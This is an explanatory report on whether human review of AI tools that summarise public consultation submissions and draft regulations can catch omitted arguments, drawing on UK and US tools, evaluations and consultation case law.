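# Human oversight of AI in public consultation and policy work: what it requires and whether it scales

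## How AI reads public input and why omissions are hard to see

In a public consultation, a government body publishes a proposal, asks questions about it and invites anyone to reply in writing before it decides. Each written reply is a submission, and the person or organisation that sent it is a contributor. Afterwards the government publishes an official summary, in which it says what it heard. The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 submissions, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, a government unit that builds AI tools. The Incubator estimates that the analysis takes hundreds of thousands of hours of civil service time, unless departments pay contractors to do it.

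The closest American equivalent is notice-and-comment rulemaking. A federal agency that wants to turn a statute into detailed regulations publishes a proposed rule, invites "data, views, or arguments" from the public, considers the comments and then issues a final rule. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments that people and organisations sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. About 25 million of them went to a single Federal Communications Commission proceeding on internet regulation, many as template letters from organised campaigns.

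Public comments do change rules. Among the comments that Spangher and colleagues matched to provisions an agency had modified, 11% had their wording carried directly into the final text. For newly added provisions, the figure was 26%. A language model did the labelling, and human reviewers upheld 80% of its direct-uptake labels in a blind check. A view that is lost before anyone with authority reads it might therefore have changed the law.

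Spangher and colleagues note that at least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to support comment analysis. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Comment analysis is a small part of a much larger expansion in federal AI use. *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (GovExec, 2026) counted 3,611 AI uses across 56 federal agencies, roughly double the year before.

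### The stages at which AI works

In the conventional method, analysts read a subset of the submissions and draw up a theme list, the set of points they think the submissions contain. Social researchers call this a codebook. A trained team then reads every submission and marks which themes it mentions, a step called theme mapping. Counting the marks shows how many submissions mention each theme, and the official summary is based on those counts.

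Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce and classify language, can now do each of these jobs. DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025, describes how one government tool finds themes. The model first labels each submission as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, then lists the topics in each batch of submissions. Later steps remove duplicates, combine similar topics into a much shorter master list, and reword the topics so that they take no side. Officials can add, edit or remove themes before the mapping begins.

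When an AI combines similar comments, a view can disappear without any obvious malfunction. "The bus is often late" and "I lose my hospital appointment when the bus is late" are close in meaning, but a merged list that keeps only the first omits the lost hospital appointment.

For the mapping, the model labels submissions one at a time, giving each several themes, one or none. The third job is writing the summary. The Australian government used AI tools to help summarise submissions on regulating AI in high-risk settings, and the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) records that staff still read every submission and checked the AI outputs against the originals. These two checks serve different purposes, explained below.

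The last stage is drafting the policy text itself. In December 2025 Lee Spell, city manager of Kingsland, Georgia (population about 20,000), gave ChatGPT another county's proposed data centre regulations and asked for a version for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), which drew on chat logs from a public records request, reports that the city council passed the resulting ordinance 3-0 less than three months later, and that one member praised the work before the vote without knowing who had done it. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Spell had not convened the public hearing that Georgia law requires on the zoning decision. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

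The US Treasury has also reported a tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Outsiders can rarely tell where such tools have influenced the result. Bridget Dooling, an administrative law scholar at Ohio State University, notes that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

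### Nominal review and meaningful oversight

Nearly every government that uses these tools promises that a person checks the results, but that check can be nominal review, a formal step that nobody could expect to change a wrong result. Meaningful oversight requires reviewers who have the information, time, skill and authority to find and correct errors, including omissions.

Spell said that every Kingsland ordinance gets human review. Yet ChatGPT wrote the city's anti-discrimination policy from a single prompt, and it passed four days later with only the contact details changed, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of Transformer's reporting. That doesn't prove that nobody read it, since a sound draft would also pass unchanged. The data centre ordinance is better evidence that the review was inadequate. *Georgia city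 manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the city's water superintendent did not recognise one of ChatGPT's water fees and called another a mistake. The superintendent knew enough to catch those errors, but the review before the vote didn't make use of that knowledge.

A plan at the US Department of Transportation shows how skilled staff can end up in much the same position. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that a presenter had told more than 100 staff that Gemini, Google's language model, could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. One employee understood the plan to be that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product." Some of the department's rule writers have decades of experience, but its general counsel wanted complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days, which leaves less time for review. Proofreading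 also checks only the words already in the draft.

### Errors that stand on the page and errors that don't

An error of commission is a false or distorted statement in the output, such as a water fee the city never set or a view no contributor expressed. Because the error appears in the text, a reviewer can check it against the source and delete it if the source does not support it. The Australian team used this kind of check when it compared an AI summary with the original submissions.

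An omission is a view that appears in the submissions but is missing from the theme list, the mapping or the summary. It is hard to spot because the reviewer has no sentence to check against the submissions.

Readers sometimes notice an omission because they know what a document should contain. At the Transportation Department's demonstration, Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, and a staff member told ProPublica that it seemed to lack the actual text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. An experienced rule writer can see this kind of gap because every such notice includes that text. Omissions from a summary of a consultation are harder to see because officials run consultations to find out what people think, so they don't know in advance which views should appear.

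In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry argues that people verifying the record of evidence behind a rule would have to confirm each item the AI relied on and also make sure that it had not missed critical information. Skerry argues that doing both properly would probably take longer than having experts build the record themselves. Public Citizen opposes agency use of AI at every stage of rulemaking, and the memo gives no timings to support this comparison, but reviewers would have to do both tasks however long they took.

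### A worked example

Suppose a county council proposes to replace a timetabled bus with minibuses that passengers book through an app. It receives 1,000 submissions containing ten themes. Only 40 contributors point out that the hospital's dialysis unit gives away the slot of any patient who arrives late, and that a booked minibus has no guaranteed arrival time. Their only other complaint is about the app. The AI system misses the dialysis theme but finds the other nine and maps them correctly. The official summary reports those nine with the right counts and is accurate throughout.

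Three measures describe how well the system did. Precision is the share of what the system reported that is really there. Recall is the share of what is really there that the system found, so one minus recall is the share omitted. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1 and lies nearer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average would. If the 1,000 submissions contain 2,000 mentions of themes in all, the system found 1,960 of them, and the scores are these:

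| What one counts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themes on the list | 9/9 = 1.00 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Mentions of all themes | 1,960/1,960 = 1.00 | 1,960/2,000 = 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mentions of the dialysis theme | undefined (0/0) | 0/40 = 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Incubator for AI uses another variant, which averages the F1 scores of individual submissions. The 40 submissions about dialysis would each have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. The other 960 would score 1, for an overall average of 0.987. The Incubator cites rules of thumb that count an F1 of at least 0.7 or 0.8 as good. The system would score well above these thresholds even though it missed the dialysis patients' concern in all 40 submissions.

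A different system might also miss 40 of 2,000 mentions but scatter the misses at random across all ten themes. Its overall precision, recall and F1 would be the same as the first system's, so these scores can't distinguish the two. Each theme would lose about 2% of its mentions, which for the dialysis theme means about one in 40, and the council would still hear about the problem. The first system's omission is systematic, meaning that it falls repeatedly on the same kind of view, writer or wording.

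There is some reason to expect systematic omissions from language models. When Spangher and colleagues had models write their own comments on proposed rules, 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims were procedural, compared with 16% of human claims. Arguments from experience made up 0.8% of that model's claims and 5.8% of the human ones. They warn that a summariser with the same lean would give an agency "what the median lawyer would have said". Their experiment tested how models write comments, not how they summarise them, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. It therefore only suggests which omissions to check for, such as arguments from experience like the dialysis theme.

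A careful reader with only the council's summary could not have spotted the gap. If the 40 submissions that raise the dialysis point had left it out and kept their complaints about the app, the counts for the nine other themes would be the same, and the system would produce the same summary of the 1,000 submissions, word for word. The reader therefore can't tell whether 40 people raised the problem or nobody did. Tracing every sentence back to the submissions that support it doesn't help, because every sentence would have support in both cases. The missing information exists only in the submissions, so somebody or something has to go back to them without the summary as a guide.

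Testing the mapping can miss the gap as well. If reviewers correct the machine's marks using the nine-theme list, they have no way to mark dialysis, and the system gets a perfect score. The Incubator for AI anticipated this and gave its reviewers a "None of the above" option for points outside the list. They used it on 4.5% of responses, and the Incubator concluded that the process had overlooked no commonly occurring theme. That is fair for common themes, but the rate alone doesn't show whether those responses were hundreds of unrelated remarks or mostly a single missing theme, such as one raised by 40 people in 1,000 (4%).

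When the Incubator compared how the tool and the reviewers ranked the themes, it also left out any theme that fewer than 5% of responses mentioned. It reasoned that small changes in count can move a rare theme a long way up or down, and that rare themes matter less to the overall interpretation. This makes sense for ranking popular concerns, but less sense when a consultation is meant to reveal consequences that nobody in the office had thought of, because the dialysis unit will give the slots away whether 40 people mention it or 400.

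### Human analysts as a yardstick

People also leave things out, so even a careful human analysis is not a perfect standard for scoring an AI's. In the conventional method, analysts draw up the list of themes from a subset of the submissions. A point that nobody in the subset makes is added only if someone notices it later.

Analysts also make mistakes. In a test that DSIT reports, two policy advisers who had worked on a past consultation each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions. They made procedural errors on 29 of the 1,200 responses, almost 2.5%, including skipping some partly or entirely. The test involved only about six hours' work and didn't measure fatigue, but attention is unlikely to improve over the weeks that a large consultation takes.

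Human reviewers disagree with each other. The two advisers chose the same themes only 62% of the time. Each agreed with a senior colleague, whose answers were treated as correct, on 70% to 73% of themes, while the AI agreed with that colleague on 62%. These figures give no credit for partial matches. In the Incubator's later and much larger evaluation, two reviewers gave identical mappings to 65% of responses, with an F1 of 0.710 between them, although both started from the same machine output and only had to correct it.

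Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because whether a sentence about a missed appointment counts as "reliability" or "health" is a matter of judgement. The Incubator for AI concedes in a footnote that nothing makes a reviewer's label the correct one. This makes omissions hard to measure, because recall is always calculated against somebody's reading of the submissions, and the calculation leaves out whatever that person overlooked. If the senior colleague had also overlooked the dialysis patients, the machine that missed them would have had perfect recall.

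## What the law asks of officials who consult and of people who review AI

Consultation law and the rules on automated systems both help define a good enough review. The first covers what must reach the decision-maker, and the second covers what the people supervising a machine must be able to do. They developed separately, and neither was written with AI summaries of public submissions in mind.

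### The duty to consider what people said

English law has no general duty to consult, as Lord Reed noted in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). The duty usually comes from a statute, and sometimes from a promise or an established practice. But a public body that consults voluntarily must still do it properly, as the Court of Appeal restated in its Royal Brompton hospital judgment.

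To consult properly, a public body must follow the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case about school closures in Brent. It must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to reply intelligently, and allow them adequate time. Then the product of the consultation "must be conscientiously taken into account". The Supreme Court endorsed all four principles in Moseley. AI analysis mainly affects the duty of conscientious consideration, because the others apply before the submissions are in.

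No minister can read 100,000 submissions, and the courts let officials summarise them. Wolfe (2020) explains in *Who needs to know what?*, a barrister's article for council lawyers, that a summary must not be so selective that the decision-maker never really considers what people said. Wolfe adds that the law treats decision-makers as knowing only what their officials passed on.

Wolfe's main example is a 2018 consultation on easing planning rules for fracking. Some contributors argued that newer research had superseded the government's technical reports on the climate effects. Civil servants told the minister that these contributors generally opposed fracking, but didn't mention the newer research. In 2019 the High Court held that the minister had unlawfully failed to consider the submissions. The Mayor of London's office lost a similar case over the closure of Wimbledon police station.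 Some contributors had wanted to delay the closure until it was clear that new IT made the station's counter redundant, but officials had not told this to the deputy mayor, who made the decision.

The fracking summary was accurate but incomplete. An AI system with a theme called "opposes fracking on environmental grounds" could have correctly assigned every one of those submissions to that theme, for a recall of 1, and left the minister just as uninformed. The law therefore requires more detail than a list of topics. A summary must keep the argument and the fact that evidence supports it, both of which tend to be lost when similar comments are merged.

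In a passage the Supreme Court quoted in Moseley, the Court of Appeal said that a consulting authority need not publicise every submission it receives. Leaving a point out of the published summary is therefore not unlawful in itself if the decision-maker learned of it some other way. But if the published summary and the minister's briefing both draw on the same AI analysis, a point the analysis omits will be missing from both.

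### When one submission is enough

In *West Dulwich Action Group v London Borough of Lambeth* (2025), the High Court found Lambeth council's traffic orders unlawful because the council had ignored a presentation from residents. The council wanted to restrict traffic in part of south London. At an online meeting in June 2024, a residents' group gave officers a 53-page presentation of its concerns, and the officers agreed to circulate it. They circulated it, but not to the people who wrote the report on which the council based its decision, and that report never mentioned it. According to Local Government Lawyer, the judge found the presentation highly relevant because it contained new information, including accident data for roads in the affected zone.

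The same judge rejected the group's complaints about the consultation itself. The residents had to show that something had gone "clearly and radically wrong" with the process as a whole, and they fell well short. The BBC's *Low-traffic neighbourhood unlawful* reports that the judge had no significant concerns about the conduct of the exercise overall. A process can therefore be sound on the whole, with a high F1 score, and still produce an unlawful decision because of one omission.

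Losing a submission does not always make a decision unlawful. Lambeth had also received a critical letter from another residents' association, but the complaint about that letter failed because the officers' report had drawn 12 separate issues from it and answered each one. The presentation mattered because it added something new. The Local Government Lawyer article also doubts that authorities must consider every reasoned document anyone sends them, for example where a consultation was open only to certain people. The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* argues that conscientious consideration has not taken place if an AI summary omitted what contributors said. That goes further than these cases, which require the omitted content to be material.

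Whether a point is material doesn't depend on how many people make it. Moseley illustrates this, although the case turned on the council's consultation document, not its analysis of the replies. Haringey council proposed to cover a funding shortfall by cutting council tax support for poorer residents. Of the 1,287 replies, at least ten suggested cutting services instead and at least 11 suggested raising council tax, which by the court's count is under 1% each. The Supreme Court held the consultation unlawful because Haringey had presented the cut in support as inevitable, without mentioning such alternatives.

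The anti-poverty campaigner Paul Nicolson saw the problem while the consultation was still open and emailed the council to oppose charging the poorest households. The council replied that it was unclear which group he wanted to protect, since protecting one group would cost the others more. Nicolson answered that other councils were absorbing the shortfall and asked why Haringey couldn't. Lord Wilson later called his protest "well-directed". No AI was involved, but the council handled the email the way a fixed theme list would. It had a category for "protect another group" but none for "don't make the cut", so it tried to fit his email into the first.

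The Incubator for AI used a 5% cut-off when it compared theme rankings. If Haringey had used the same cut-off to decide what its councillors heard, they would not have heard either suggestion.

DSIT seems to have understood this when it consulted on children's use of social media in 2026. The *Summary of evidence document* (2026) notes that a consultation is meant to bring out the range of insights on a policy and is not a poll. Officials read all 279 individual emails themselves because many were rich in evidence and came from organisations with an unusual perspective. In some cases they highlighted a point that only one contributor had made. Consult processed the 24,534 replies to the full questionnaire and flagged evidence-rich answers, and officials directly reviewed those that fitted no existing theme.

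The published tables are less informative about rare points. DSIT used "very few" for any theme in up to 5% of answers, so on a question with 20,000 answers it could mean anywhere from one person to a thousand. A row labelled "Other" covers answers about issues outside the listed themes without naming them. A minister who had seen only that row would know that some people had raised other issues but not what they were, which is roughly what the fracking minister knew.

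### Whose views go missing

Some omissions also raise a problem under the public sector equality duty. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies in Great Britain to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty doesn't dictate the outcome, but before deciding, officials must consider the effects on disabled people, ethnic minorities and other protected groups with an open mind and adequate information. In the bus example, the 40 submissions about dialysis describe a likely effect on disabled people. A council that never learned of this effect would struggle to show that it had considered it.

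The duty can extend to the software. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. By analogy, a department that uses a language model to read submissions should find out whether the model misses some groups' views more often than others'.

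The Consultation Institute's *AI and Code Framing* warns that models handle formal, standard English best and have more trouble with dialect, very short messages and the English of non-native speakers. It suggests having bilingual reviewers check the AI's summaries of a sample of submissions from non-native speakers. The Institute, a professional body that sells training in this field, offers no measurements for current models. Still, under the facial recognition case, the public body is responsible for finding out whether its model has these problems.

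### The American duty to answer

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the relevant matter that commenters present and to explain the basis and purpose of its final rule. Courts also require agencies to respond to significant comments, a duty the Supreme Court restated in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015). The federal appeals court in Washington set out a test for significance in 1977. Under that test, a comment is significant if it raises a point that would bear on the decision if true and would call for a change in the rule if adopted, regardless of how many people made the point.

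In Ohio v. EPA (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend a large air pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to one concern. Commenters had asked whether the rule's cost calculations would still hold if some covered states dropped out. The case arose under the Clean Air Act, whose standard of review is very similar to the Administrative Procedure Act's.

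American agencies must answer significant points in public, so a company that raised one can search the final rule for a reply. Omissions are harder to find in England, where a contributor may never see the briefing that went to the minister.

The duty also covers attachments, which hold much of the content. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, collected 786,197 comments sent to the EPA between 2010 and 2022 and found that 56.8% consisted only of an attachment. An AI tool that reads only the text box would miss more than half of these comments. The loss would be systematic, since many organisations send their arguments as PDFs.

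None of this requires an agency to change its mind. Fan and Yao cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the text in response. In their own sample of 36 rulemakings, agencies revised 62% of the requirements that drew at least one opposing comment and 68% of those that drew at least one supporting comment, a difference that could be due to chance. If agencies simply counted comments for and against, they should have revised the opposed requirements more often. This is some evidence that such a count leaves out most of what an agency can use, though the study could not show what caused any particular revision.

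### Rules on human involvement in automated systems

Consultation law covers in detail which arguments must reach decision-makers, but it includes almost nothing on how to supervise an automated system. The rules on automated systems deal with supervision more fully than with the handling of arguments, but most of them apply to decisions about individuals.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2023, the EU's highest court interpreted this broadly, holding that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Similarly, an AI summary might count as the real decision when a minister simply follows it. But Article 22 would still apply only if the decision significantly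 affected the person whose data the system processed, and marking a submission as "concerned about reliability" does not significantly affect its writer.

The UK has replaced Article 22 with a looser regime under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, as *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains. Since 5 February 2026, when a significant decision about someone is solely automated, that person has had the right to be told about it, respond to it, have a human step in and challenge the result. A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so these safeguards do not apply when someone is, even if the AI materially influenced the result. Consultation analysis is outside the regime for two separate reasons. It decides nothing about an individual contributor, and a minister or council takes the final decision.

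Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes oversight in the most detail. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these duties come close to defining meaningful oversight. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but Stephenson Harwood (2026), a law firm, reported that negotiations on a package that would delay this to late 2027 were due to open in April. The date matters little for consultations, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, policing, welfare benefits, courts and attempts to influence elections, but not the analysis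 of public submissions.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board revised in 2025, covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about a department's clients. It grades these systems on four levels of impact and requires a person to make the final decision at the top two. A federal department can use AI to summarise what the public thinks of a proposed policy without meeting any of these requirements, because a summary is not a decision about a client.

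The main US guidance is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires testing, an impact assessment, trained operators and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety. Its list of uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact does not include comment analysis. An agency could reasonably say that a summary of comments is only one input to a rule. That argument would be much weaker for the Transportation Department's plan to have Gemini draft most of the regulation itself.

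The UK government's AI Playbook (2025) covers consultation tools because it applies to all government use of AI. It tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, but it is guidance and leaves them to work out which stages those are.

These rules protect a person whom a machine might wrongly refuse a loan or a benefit. They leave a gap when a machine's consultation summary drops an argument, because the machine has made no decision about any particular person, even though the resulting policy may affect thousands of people a little or a few people badly.

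### Whether an older duty fills the gap

Huq proposes filling part of this gap with a duty from a 1970s case, Secretary of State for Education v Tameside. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the minister ordered it to go ahead with a plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could do so without their help. The court held the order unlawful. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

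Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, those steps should include checking whether the system is suitable and reliable. For a consultation, that would mean asking how the department knows the tool hasn't left out an important argument. An official who asks only whether the summary is accurate asks the wrong question, much as the minister did in Tameside.

The weakness of this route is that authorities can easily meet its standard. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, and it is not enough that further checks would have been sensible. A department with a respectable accuracy evaluation would probably pass, even if the evaluation barely tested for omissions. Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, has suggested more searching review where AI puts important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing test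 can adapt, since the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes to a rational decision. Huq is arguing for how the law should develop, and cites no case in which a court has applied this reasoning to AI. In a lecture, the UK Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) also treats judicial review as not yet adequately suited, in some respects, to scrutinising government AI.

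Together, the two bodies of law still give a usable standard. Every materially distinct argument should reach the decision-maker with its supporting evidence, however few people made it. Reviewers need the competence, time and authority to notice when an argument is missing, and the public body should have evidence that its checks can find such gaps.

### Green's objection

Most oversight policies fail on that last requirement, according to the legal and technology scholar Ben Green. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

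Green argues that people can't do what the policies require. In the studies Green reviews, people often defer to bad algorithmic advice, override good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart, and explanations of the output don't reliably help. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and, when something goes wrong, shifts the blame to the reviewer from the officials who chose the system or the company that sold it. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts using the algorithm.

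Defenders of oversight mostly accept the evidence but dispute how widely it applies. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. On this view, the failures Green describes are failures of design. Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may also be untrustworthy, with collective decisions, limited mandates and outside scrutiny. Both replies concede a good deal to Green, because a policy that simply places a person at the end of the process would not meet the requirements of either.

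Consultation analysis also differs from much of the work behind Green's evidence because reviewers can check the AI's summary against the submissions. An official reviewing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend can't check it in this way, because the outcome is still in the future. Reviewers of consultations lose this advantage if they see only the AI's theme list or summary, and they lose some of it if they see that output first and their judgement moves towards it.

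Green's point about legitimacy is harder to answer. Under the UK's new data protection rules, a public body is exempt from the extra safeguards if there is meaningful human involvement. When people worry about the use of AI in consultations, the usual reply is that officials checked the results. That reassurance lacks evidence unless someone has tested whether such checks find missing arguments.

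### The challenge to the social media consultation

The consultation on children's social media use, which DSIT analysed with Consult, nearly tested some of this in court. In March 2026 two fathers, Harry Amies and Pete Montgomery, threatened DSIT with judicial review. GB News' *Keir Starmer's social media ban plans could be derailed* reported that their first letter was about privacy. Families who answered two of the surveys had to accept terms that allowed a research company to share their data with firms including Meta and Google.

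MLex's *UK tech minister could face challenge over AI use in online safety* (2026) reported that by mid-April lawyers for two campaigners were also objecting that using AI to summarise submissions created conflicts of interest and risked bias. City AM's *Starmer targets social media giants as Kendall faces AI legal threat* reported that the analysis was expected to run on Microsoft and Amazon infrastructure and could use models from Meta, Google and X, companies that the proposals would affect.

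The consultation closed in May as planned, and the UK government's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) records that ministers responded in stages in June and July. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the AI complaint, or on AI-assisted consultation analysis anywhere else.

The threatened claim was mainly about a conflict of interest, which is a reason to suspect that a model might play down criticism of its maker but doesn't identify any criticism that was left out. The fracking and West Dulwich cases suggest that contributors could challenge an omission more directly by showing what they told the government and what the decision-maker received. Lambeth could prove that its officers had circulated the 53-page presentation, but it lost because the people writing the report hadn't taken it into account. A log showing that an official opened a submission, or that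 a model processed it, would be no better a defence.

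## Choosing which steps people review

Officials who use AI on a consultation can check the theme list, the mapping or the official summary. Large consultations seldom leave time to check all three thoroughly, so someone has to decide which checks get the most staff time. In the first live use of Consult, the Incubator for AI's tool, officials checked the themes and the mapping. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) argues for concentrating on the themes and making the mapping check optional.

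### How Consult works

Consult generates a list of themes, and the model maps submissions to them only after the policy team has edited the list and signed it off. Before generating the list, Consult adds background from the consultation document to each consultation question to clarify what the question refers to. According to DSIT's transparency record, it also gives a reason for each theme it assigns during the mapping.

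That first live use was a Scottish consultation on licensing non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as Botox injections, which received 2,207 submissions. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* describes two checks. In the first, officials turned the AI tool's long list of themes into a short one by adding, splitting and combining themes, and kept some less common ones they thought important. The stated purpose was to make the themes relevant to the policy questions. In the second, after the tool had assigned themes to the submissions, a team member read every submission and corrected the assignments. The stated purpose was to make sure they were accurate. Officials could add a theme the tool had missed, but looking for missing themes was not a stated purpose of either check.

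In their evaluation of the pilot, *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, Makinson and colleagues (2025) found that the theme list was harder to review than the mapping of answers to themes. They describe changing the themes as "cognitively demanding and time intensive", and report that Consult "struggled to identify missing themes". Checking the mapping took a median of 23 seconds per answer. They suggest generating themes over more rounds and having officials work with the long list of themes.

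Part of the difficulty may be what the officials were shown. According to the Department for Transport, they saw each proposed theme with example answers that supported it. Analysts on the Big Listen, a consultation by the schools inspectorate Ofsted, similarly read the 20 sentences closest in meaning to each AI-generated theme. Such examples show whether contributors raised a theme. But the examples are chosen to fit the themes, so this method doesn't pick out submissions that raise points the model missed. In the bus consultation, officials might see a submission about dialysis as an example of complaints about the app, but only by luck.

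The Incubator is still testing Consult with a few live consultations and plans a wider roll-out in 2027, according to its page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

### How CAT works

The Department for Transport built CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The department's officials review the themes alongside submissions that were not chosen using those themes.

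CAT first makes several passes over all the answers to a question. For each pass it shuffles the answers into a new random order and divides them into batches, because a model can treat text differently depending on its position in a long prompt. The passes produce many duplicate themes, but also a more varied set. CAT then merges similar themes, gives each merged theme a title and description, and records why it merged them. Users can trace a merged theme back to the original ones.

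It also extracts "golden insights", points that only a few contributors made but that could matter to policy. In a consultation on booking rules for driving tests, each question received about 25,600 answers on average, from which officials ended up with an average of 16 main themes and 64 golden insights.

People then read a random sample of answers beside the theme list. A calculator gives a suggested sample size. Users reported spending an average of 160 minutes per 100 answers. They can add, remove, reword, merge or split themes, and they also review the golden insights. Finally, several models map every answer to the revised list, and CAT assigns a theme to an answer only if a majority of the models agree on it.

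CAT sends a theme to the merging step if even one pass finds it, but marks a theme in the mapping only if a majority of passes agree. Suppose three models independently read an oddly worded answer, and each has a 40% chance of recognising the point. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, but the chance that at least two do is only 35%, lower than for a single model. If the point is plainly worded and each model has a 90% chance of recognising it, the majority gets it right 97% of the time. Majority voting therefore makes CAT more likely to recognise easy points but less likely to recognise hard ones. Both effects would be smaller in practice, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. The Department found that voting improved the mapping overall, but this could hide a loss among unusual answers.

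### Why later steps can't restore a missing theme

The mapping can only use themes on the list. If the list has no dialysis theme, the 40 submissions that raise the problem will still be marked as complaints about the app, so they won't stand out as submissions that fit no theme.

The losses at each step multiply:

share of mentions reported = share whose theme is on the list × share of those the mapping finds × share of those the summary keeps

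In the Department's blind tests, CAT found about 75% of the themes that people had identified, and when it mapped answers to a list written by people, its recall was 90%. If the missing themes are as common as the others and the summary keeps everything, about 68% of mentions (0.75 × 0.90) are retained. Perfecting the mapping would raise that to 75%, while perfecting the theme list would raise it to 90%. If the missing themes are rarer, fewer mentions are lost, but a quarter of the themes are still missing. On these figures, the Department is right to have people review the theme list first.

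An earlier experiment by Francis and colleagues (2024), three of whom also worked on CAT, measured the combined effect. According to the Department for Transport, it compared people's mapping to themes written by people with a model's mapping to themes generated by a model. The best F1 score was 0.45, and the 20 models tested found between 46% and 80% of the human themes. Those models are now old, but even a better model can't assign a theme that isn't on its list. Some of the gap probably came from legitimate differences in how finely people and models divide up a subject. CAT's developers also encountered this difference, with past human analyses that used themes as broad as "Benefits (general)" where CAT listed specific benefits.

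People can correct the list of themes if the process lets them go back to it. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 submissions to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240. Adding a theme and running the mapping again is therefore quick and cheap, and most of the extra work is checking the new marks. A reviewer who finds a missing theme at the mapping stage needs the authority to reopen a list the policy team has already signed off, and the timetable needs to allow for it.

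### The case for leaving the mapping unchecked

The Department argues for making the mapping check optional. People choose whether to reply to a consultation, so 47% of contributors doesn't represent 47% of the public, and a common theme isn't necessarily more important than a rare one. Human analysts also make mapping mistakes. The Department's internal guidance therefore prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages. If officials use the counts this loosely, modest errors do little harm, and staff time is better spent on the themes and on interpreting the results.

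This fits the case law, under which a point can be material however few people make it. But some people in government give the counts more weight. The Incubator's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* calls the ranking of themes "the key driver of policy recommendations". If officials use rankings that way, errors in the mapping can change policy.

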